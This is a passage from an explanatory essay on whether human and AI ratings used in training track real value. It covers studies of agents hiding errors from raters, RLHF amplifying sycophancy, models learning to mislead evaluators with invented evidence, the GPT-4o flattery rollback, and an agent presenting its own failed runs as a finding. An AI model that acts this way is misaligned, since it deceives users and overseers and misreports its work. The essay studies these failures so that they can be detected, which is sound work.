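Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms limits the possible gain. Allowing the system to change more does not help without more comparisons, and the allowed change should grow only with the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the possible gain by only about 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99%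 of the variation in performance.

Both experiments treated a machine's score as the truth, so they show what goes wrong when a reward model imitates its raters imperfectly, but not the effect of the raters' own bias. More comparisons improve the imitation, but if the raters ignore the village, a reward model that imitates them perfectly won't account for it either, and the gold reward will keep rising while the agent tramples the wheat.

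### Raters who see only part of what happened

OpenAI ran into the problem of hidden evidence in 2017, when it used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand moved between the camera and the ball, so on video it appeared to be holding the ball. The evaluators approved, and the training reinforced the movement, although nobody had intended to teach it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the general effects of such training in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Each course of events has a true score and an apparent score, which is what a rater who has seen only part of the events expects the true score to be. The amount by which the apparent score exceeds the true score is the overestimation error, and the amount by which it falls short is the underestimation error. If raters prefer whatever seems better to them, ordinary training pushes the agent towards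 the highest apparent score.

An agent shows deceptive inflation, compared with some reference agent, if it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent score. The agent need not intend to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The following numbers are invented. The installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 10 points. A failure with a visible error message scores −2. The agent can also hide the message, which makes a failure worse for the user and lowers its true score to −4. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent never tried, which would score 0. The rater therefore scores a hidden failure at −1 instead of −4. Since a visible failure scores −2, hiding errors raises the agent's rating.

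Overjustification is the opposite fault. The agent reduces the average underestimation error but lowers the true score. Suppose another installation always works and is worth 10 points, but leaves nothing in the log. The rater thinks there is a 60% chance that it worked and a 40% chance that the agent skipped it, so the rater values it at 6 points. A long, detailed log would prove that it worked but would waste 2 points' worth of the user's time.

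| Agent's habit | Average apparent score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Hides errors | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Installs quietly | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Writes a long log | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In each pair, training on the ratings favours the habit with the lower true score. It encourages concealment when raters trust an empty log too much, and tedious reports when they trust it too little.

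Lang and colleagues compared two agents in their model. One has the best possible apparent score but not the best true score, and the other has the best true score but not the best apparent score. They proved that, relative to the second agent, the first must show at least one of these two faults, deceptive inflation or overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to apparent scores. Lang and colleagues consider the last assumption optimistic, since real raters make other mistakes as well.

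The result depends on what raters believe. In the example, the agent no longer gains by hiding errors once the rater thinks there is more than a 50% chance that an empty log conceals a failure. If raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, their estimates would be right on average. A training method can also try to account for what raters could not see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simple cases, and it led to the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to tell good behaviour from bad.

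### How a slight preference grows

Raters who see everything may still lean slightly towards answers that agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed how training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose a user states something false, and the untrained model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this gives agreeing answers a reward about 0.2 higher. If rewards don't otherwise differ, ideal training with strength t changes the odds of agreement as follows:

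odds after = odds before × exp(t × 0.2)

A higher t means that the developer gives more weight to reward and less to staying close to the original model.

| Training strength t | Answers that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters' preference stays at 55% throughout. A preference this small is hard to detect. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues' test of sycophantic answers was too small to rule out one of this size.

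Real rewards vary among agreeing answers and among correcting ones, so a few answers with extreme scores can change the outcome. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they compared 64 answers that endorsed the mistake with 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. With best-of-n sampling, increasing n led the model to endorse more mistakes on these questions and fewer on the others. Optimisation therefore amplifies whichever kind of answer the reward model scores higher, which was the correction on most of the questions tested.

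They also proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim, and calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement. But the developer needs a program that reliably detects agreement, and the trained model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

### Did training teach a model to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether such training makes people worse judges, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' output on 250 questions from each, before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers,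 writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in turn. They had trained one on evaluations of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that people rely on a few simple tests, and this reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

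| Task and reward | Raters' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The raters put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes in the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model wrote more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the raters' own tests.

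Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. In the reading task, the program cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By an AI model's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. The language model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could do little except make the arguments sound more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the language model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

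They then corrected the version that used Arena votes by switching to a newer language model, supplying the full passages and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen's team defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software often shortens texts and that real raters don't have time to check a long article. The second point is somewhat convincing, but the original paper had presented its training as standard and mentioned neither limitation.

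The critique undermines only part of the original study. Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the program had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions, which is a smaller fault. The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that a model can become more persuasive when its training gives it no way to become more accurate, but weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect when the model can find the right answer.

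*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between approval and honesty. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, up 48%. On a shopping test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading selections of true facts.

### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accepted that training on feedback can encourage misleading behaviour, and noted that this had already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback. The best-documented case is an update that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

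OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the updated model was too flattering and agreeable, and that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

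Before the release, the usual automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required for a release measured it. The company released the update because of the users' approval, despite its testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

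The trial with users was a poor check on the new signal because both relied on users' immediate reactions. If people tend to like being agreed with, a model that agrees with them will earn more reward in training and also do better in the trial. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were at least a separate source of evidence.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

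OpenAI then announced that it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the user trials looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new versions early. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, and to let users choose between personalities.

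OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change may have contributed, so these accounts don't prove that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. The episode does fit a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a request also judges the answer. That person may believe a mistake in the request and so prefer an answer that repeats it. To test this, a developer would have to train one model on users' ratings and another on outsiders' ratings of the same answers.

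### Why developers still train on ratings

The alternative to rater judgement is often a formula, and formulas fail too. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising system trained on ROUGE, a score based on how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Its summaries scored highly but were barely readable, and human raters would have quickly rejected them. Gao and colleagues list summarising, answering questions and general assistance among the tasks for which developers have instead used reward models trained on people's preferences. Training on ratings is not always the best approach, as the scripted Minecraft agents showed.

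Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment also supports training on ratings. Their reward model was trained on people's general preferences among chatbot answers, not to check these reading questions, but training on it still raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. When the model has the information it needs, giving the right answer can be the easiest way to get a good rating.

Over-optimisation is also a matter of degree. The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose before it fell, and so did the value of the village house. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a similar result for much more capable systems. Under certain conditions, a system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe if it is capable enough, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable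 results. A developer who sees only the rating, however, cannot tell when value has started to fall.

The strongest argument for human ratings may be that people can change them. Raters can object to a system's new trick the first time they see it, whereas a formula stays wrong until someone notices and rewrites it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that updating an incomplete goal can keep improving people's situation under certain conditions. At each step, the goal must include the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources needed to improve them. The machine must also change the world slowly compared with how often people intervene, waste no resources, and leave people able to change the goal.

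OpenAI's update came fairly close to these conditions. The company noticed the flattery within days and could still go back to the old model. The problems in the village house example would be harder to fix. If the developer collected fresh comparisons after every round of training, raters would soon notice a tour that had become absurdly long. But they would keep approving of an agent that trampled the wheat off camera, and each new round of ratings would train it to do so again.

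## How to check whether ratings track real-world value

Minecraft records every block, so a developer who suspected an agent of trampling wheat off camera could compare the game's log with the ratings. Showing the same videos to more people would not help, because none of them could see the field. Their agreement could even be misleading, as in the invented village example, where two panels of ten raters agreed with each other at 0.95 but each panel's ratings correlated only 0.35 with value.

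A useful check therefore needs information that the raters' shared habits could not have affected, such as a fault that a researcher planted or an outcome that became known months later. It makes sense to start with checks that don't require waiting for outcomes.

### Checks before any outcome is known

Suppose a tenants' charity wants a chatbot that explains letters from landlords. Before collecting any ratings, the charity should write down what ought to count. Giving the correct deadline for a reply might matter most, followed by explaining the tenant's options. A friendly tone might count a little, and extra length not at all once the tenant has everything they need. If the charity looked at the ratings first, it could easily persuade itself that the highest-rated answers deserved their ratings. The list should also say whether one wrong deadline outweighs everything else. Otherwise each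 rater will decide this alone, as the BASALT raters had to when weighing damage to the village.

The charity can then ask raters to judge each item separately and to give an overall verdict, as the 2022 BASALT form did. With a few hundred answers, it can estimate how strongly each item predicts the overall verdict and compare those weights with its list. Having different people answer the separate questions helps, because someone who already likes a reply may give it good marks for everything.

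If the deadline turns out to have little weight in the ratings, raters may not care about it, or they may be unable to tell when it is wrong. To find out which, the charity can take 50 correct replies, change the deadline in each from 14 days to 28, and mix them with ordinary replies. If raters notice the error in 30 of them, they catch about 60% of such errors, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 72%. Raters who notice the error but still give the reply top marks need clearer instructions about how much the deadline matters. Those who miss it may need a copy of the law or more time.

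The charity must also count how often raters object to a correct deadline, because a rater who objects to everything would catch every planted fault. Researchers can plant only the faults they have thought of, and these may be easier to spot than the chatbot's own.

Another check is to change one feature of a reply, for example by adding bold headings, and keep the rest the same. Style control estimates the effect of headings from ordinary votes, but an experiment can rule out that headings only seem to help because better replies tend to have more of them. A small preference takes many comparisons to detect. If raters choose the version with headings 55% of the time, the charity needs about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

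Wording can have a much larger effect in single cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes two texts, one about "boron control systems" and the other about "boron levels", that had essentially the same meaning but received ratings 100 points apart. One pair is weak evidence about raters in general, but it is a good reason to test several wordings before trusting a rating.

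### A validation study

The most direct check is to compare ratings with later outcomes. Suppose the charity collects ratings of 100 replies, each sent to a different tenant. Six months later, caseworkers who have not seen the ratings read the files and score how well each dispute turned out. The correlation between ratings and outcomes is 0.60.

Random errors in either set of scores make this correlation lower than it would otherwise be. Statisticians call this attenuation, and if the errors are independent it follows a simple formula:

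observed r = true r × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcome)

Suppose two separate sets of ratings of the same replies have a correlation of 0.80, and two caseworkers' scores for the same files have a correlation of 0.70. The square root of 0.80 × 0.70 is about 0.75, so an observed r of 0.60 gives a true r of 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. The charity would find this correlation if it had endless raters and perfectly scored outcomes. Since it will never have endless raters, it should correct only for errors in the outcome scores when deciding how far to trust the ratings it uses. This gives 0.60/√0.70, or about 0.72.

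The correction removes the effect of noise but not of bias. In the village example, where value contains no random error, dividing 0.35 by the square root of 0.95 gives 0.36, the correlation that an unlimited number of biased raters would have reached. A true r below 1 doesn't always mean the raters are biased, because good advice may not help a tenant whose landlord ignores the law. In the lens model, this would lower predictability, which better raters cannot improve.

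With 100 cases, the estimate is also rough. To find its margin of error, researchers convert the observed correlation to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 0.693 for an r of 0.60. They add and subtract 1.96/√(100 − 3), or 0.199, and convert the results back to correlations, which gives a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.71. Dividing both ends by 0.75 gives a range of about 0.61 to 0.95 for the true correlation, but the real uncertainty is wider because the two reliabilities are also estimates. With 400 cases, the interval for the observed correlation would be 0.53 to 0.66.

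The correlation between ratings and outcomes also depends on which replies are included. A cautious charity might send tenants only the better-rated half of the replies, and so never learn what the others would have done. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.60 across all replies shrinks to about 0.41 within that half, even though the raters are just as good. Adding some gibberish would raise the correlation, since almost anyone can see that gibberish is worse than advice. A high correlation across very good and very bad systems is therefore weak evidence that raters can choose between two good ones.

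### Repeating the study after training

A validation study covers only the replies the charity had at the time. If the developer then trains the chatbot on the ratings, the study needs repeating with new replies, because features that used to occur together may no longer do so after training. With 100 cases before training and 100 after, a fall in the correlation from 0.60 to 0.30 would be clear evidence of lower validity, but a fall to 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

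The charity should also compare the average outcomes. A correlation measures whether better-rated replies have better outcomes than worse-rated ones, so it won't change if all the outcomes get worse by the same amount. In the shopping experiment with hindsight feedback, the two chatbots received almost the same first ratings, but buyers regretted their decisions far more often after using one than after using the other.

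Developers who want to know whether raters prefer a new version of a model to the old one should have them compare the two directly. Otherwise, developers must infer this from each version's results against other models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that this indirect method makes closely related models look too evenly matched. Votes between versions of the same model were as one-sided as the Bradley-Terry formula would predict if the gap between their scores were 37% larger. For example, the scores of yi-large-preview and yi-large gave the preview version a 55% chance of winning, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive comparisons. When two answers are nearly alike, voters probably judge them on the few details that differ.

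### Rules or opinions

The designer also has to tell raters what to do with their own opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, the designer writes rules and raters apply them even when they disagree. A social media company needs this if it wants a program to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, which suits a researcher who wants to know how opinions vary.

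Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The groups differed only in their instructions. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they all agree on every post.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
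| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters agreed 74% of the time, but the kappa of 0.20 implies that people answering at random, with the same overall share of "hateful" labels, would have agreed about 67% of the time. The short definition did no better than asking for personal feelings, and the two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts. A designer who gives raters a paragraph of guidance may therefore think the raters are applying a standard when they are giving their own opinions.

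Detailed rules can reduce both errors by telling raters to ignore length, which they overweight, and to look up the deadline, which they would otherwise miss. But if the charity forgets to mention that a reply must not reveal the tenant's new address to the landlord, raters who follow the rules carefully may all overlook that disclosure. Their high agreement would then partly reflect the charity's oversight. Rules also can't remove every habit. Röttger and colleagues cite research on hate speech labels in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias but did not eliminate it.

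Raters asked for their opinions will still overweight some features, since those who like a cheerful tone will keep rewarding it. But one of them may object to the address. A single objection barely changes the average of 20 ratings, so the charity would have to read the comments as well as the scores. It also can't easily tell whether a lone dissenter has noticed a real problem or made a mistake. A representative sample of opinions is also expensive. Röttger and colleagues mention a study with 641 raters that covered only 15 examples.

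They recommend choosing one approach for each dataset, because a mixture of rules and opinions is hard to interpret. A designer can still use both in turn. The charity could collect opinions on a small set of replies, add whatever it had overlooked to its rules, and then have other raters apply the rules.

Rules are especially useful when a reply has two reasonable readings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a chatbot that said it had no strong opinion when asked whether Kanye is a good role model. The reply received scores of 87 and 54. One rater might see it as balanced and another as evasive, and the developer could not work out which quality it wanted to reward by collecting more votes.

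### Finding out where a bias comes from

Some statistical tools can locate a problem among particular raters or features. A many-facet Rasch model estimates how severe each rater is. In its usual form, the chance Pk that a rater gives score k instead of the next score down depends on four numbers:

log(Pk/Pk−1) = quality of the reply − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − height of step k

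Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give a certain reply a 3 or a 4. For a rater one unit more severe, the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 fall from 1 to exp(−1), or 0.37, so when this rater gives one of those two scores, it will be a 4 only 27% of the time. Once the model has estimated every rater's severity, it can adjust the scores of replies that happened to get a harsh rater. It can also be used to identify a rater who is unusually lenient about deadlines in particular.

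A rater's severity is only relative to the other raters, so if all of them are too lenient about deadlines, none of them will look lenient. The model is also less useful for pairwise comparisons, because a harsh rater is harsh to both responses.

Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as the replies, the raters or the wording of the instructions. Kishore demonstrates it with artificial ratings by AI models, so the figures are not evidence about real raters. The ratings from one model with one set of instructions were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.93. Reliability fell to 0.74 when the analysis also counted differences between models and between wordings as error.

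The same calculation helps a designer decide how to spend a budget.

| Ratings of each reply | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One model, one wording, rated once | 0.74 |
| One model, one wording, rated five times | 0.78 |
| One model, four wordings | 0.84 |
| Two models, two wordings each | 0.88 |

Five ratings from the same source were less useful than four from varied sources. A designer could do the same analysis with human raters from different backgrounds, though any bias they all shared would still count as agreement.

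Both methods require the researcher to say in advance which sources or features to examine. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles from a set of preferences, so that people can inspect them for bias. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses another method to discover features. It converts the two answers in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. A language model names each feature based on examples, using labels such as "uses emojis". Finally, a formula estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

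They applied the method to seven public datasets. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
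| Reddit | Slang or informal language | +7 |

A developer who combined the Arena and Anthropic data would train a model on conflicting preferences about refusals. Movva and colleagues used this finding to relabel the harmful Arena examples, and the resulting model scored 37% higher on a standard safety test with no loss in general performance.

The features accounted for about 67% of what an ordinary reward model could predict about the votes. In 60% of cases, at least one feature that applied to a pair also matched the reason the rater gave, compared with 33% for features chosen at random.

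This method is better at finding features that raters may overweight than features they miss. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical representation of a text probably doesn't capture whether it is right. If a rater voted for a confident falsehood, the method would therefore detect at most a preference for confidence. The associations it finds may also not be causal, so surprising features still have to be tested in experiments that vary one feature at a time.

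Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both replies in every pair give the right deadline, no number of votes will show whether raters care about deadlines. Before deciding that raters overlook a feature, a designer should check that the replies in at least some pairs differed on it.

### When raters' standards change

Raters can change even if the AI system stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of fixed model versions, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both years for a simple comparison, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

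Harder questions don't seem to explain the change, since it also appeared among easy English requests. New voters don't seem to explain it either, since the share rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same internet address, though an address is an imperfect way to follow a person. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Most likely, better models had raised everyone's expectations.

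Voters' choices between the two answers were steadier. During 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by about 14 points. (The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.) This is a good reason to use comparisons to track progress. Across the whole site, the models of August 2024 would have beaten those of May 2023 about 78% of the time, but the share of "both are bad" votes, which was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, didn't show this progress.

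The data can't show whether the voters learned to spot real faults or began demanding more for no good reason. Either way, a "bad" label from 2023 means something different from one from 2024, so a developer who trains on both is mixing two standards.

A developer can correct for drift in raters' judgements fairly cheaply by keeping a few old models unchanged and having raters judge them alongside the new ones. If the old models' ratings fall by five points, the developer can attribute five points of any fall in the new models' ratings to the raters. When the researchers estimated the drift from other models and subtracted it, the average monthly rise in a model's "both are bad" votes dropped from 1.40 points to 0.19.

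### Expert graders and rubrics

A designer can also replace ordinary raters with people who know the work. OpenAI's GDPval has experienced professionals judge work from their own occupations, and its HealthBench grades medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. A rubric, or written list of criteria, points graders to things a casual reader would miss, and they give no credit for polish unless it is on the list.

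Even experts' ratings can fail to track real-world value if the tasks they grade differ from the actual job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In the actual job, a person would often have to work out what the task was.

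Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, partly avoided this problem by testing models on its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model's score was the share of rubric items it met, judged by the standard Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch was content to hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% each.

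Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which might have impressed a rater who read only the write-up.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those two newer ones. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. A company that relied on the index would have learned which models were strongest, but not that their work fell short of an employee's.

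A small lead on the index may not show up in the work either. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but the two tied when graded by hand.

With so few tasks, even a large gap between two models would be uncertain. If one model averaged 17 points more than another on 11 tasks, and the difference varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 34. Rankings also depend on the kind of work tested. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks that the team made with 14 specialist partners. GDPx covers fields such as chip design, law and biology, where its makers expect the best models to matter most, and leaves out government and real estate. A model that ranks first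 on GDPx could still be worse than a rival at Epoch's research.

Epoch's standard has an advantage over most ratings because the organisation acts on it. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that work. If the charts had only looked acceptable, the staff who use them would probably have noticed.

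A reply can get a high rubric score despite a serious mistake, though. If the charity's rubric has ten equally weighted items, a reply that gets only the deadline wrong scores 90%, but the tenant may still lose their home. For items this important, whether the reply gets the item right is a better guide to its value than its average score.

### AI graders and assistants

Experts are expensive, so developers increasingly have AI models apply the rubric. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared several ways of doing this. Giving a model the whole rubric at once worked best, reducing its grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points. In several cases the model was at least as accurate as non-experts, using less than a thousandth of the time and money.

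Splitting the rubric into separate criteria made the AI graders consistently less accurate. Designers can still ask about each factor, because separate answers help to explain a verdict even if adding them up gives a worse one. But the result is a reason to test a detailed form before using it to produce scores. Dev and colleagues still suggest trying a list of items with smaller models or very long rubrics.

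AI graders have their own biases. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they can reward longer and more hedged descriptions of a picture even when the facts about it stay the same. It also found that, in a widely used dataset rated by an AI model, preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many expressions such as "might be" and "appears to" as rejected answers of similar length. The human raters in the tone experiment by Hosking and colleagues did the opposite and gave cautious answers low marks, so replacing people with an AI grader may exchange one bias for another.

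The checks for human raters also work for AI graders, and cost much less to run. A designer can test an AI grader on hundreds of planted faults in an afternoon. *Skewed Score*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers a statistical framework that researchers can use to look for a grader's biases while they analyse its scores.

An AI model could instead assist human raters, for example by marking deadlines that look wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies contain a wrong deadline, and the assistant flags 90% of the wrong deadlines and 10% of the correct ones. It will flag 45 wrong deadlines and 95 correct ones, so about two thirds of its warnings will be false. Raters who check every warning properly could catch 45 errors, compared with 30 if they work without the assistant and still catch only 60%. Raters who tire of false warnings and start dismissing them may do worse than before. The charity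 can find out by planting the same faults for two groups of raters and giving only one group the assistant. It should also examine the five errors the assistant missed. If they all involve the same unusual type of lease, tenants with that lease will keep getting the wrong deadline, and raters who rely on the warnings will be less likely to notice.
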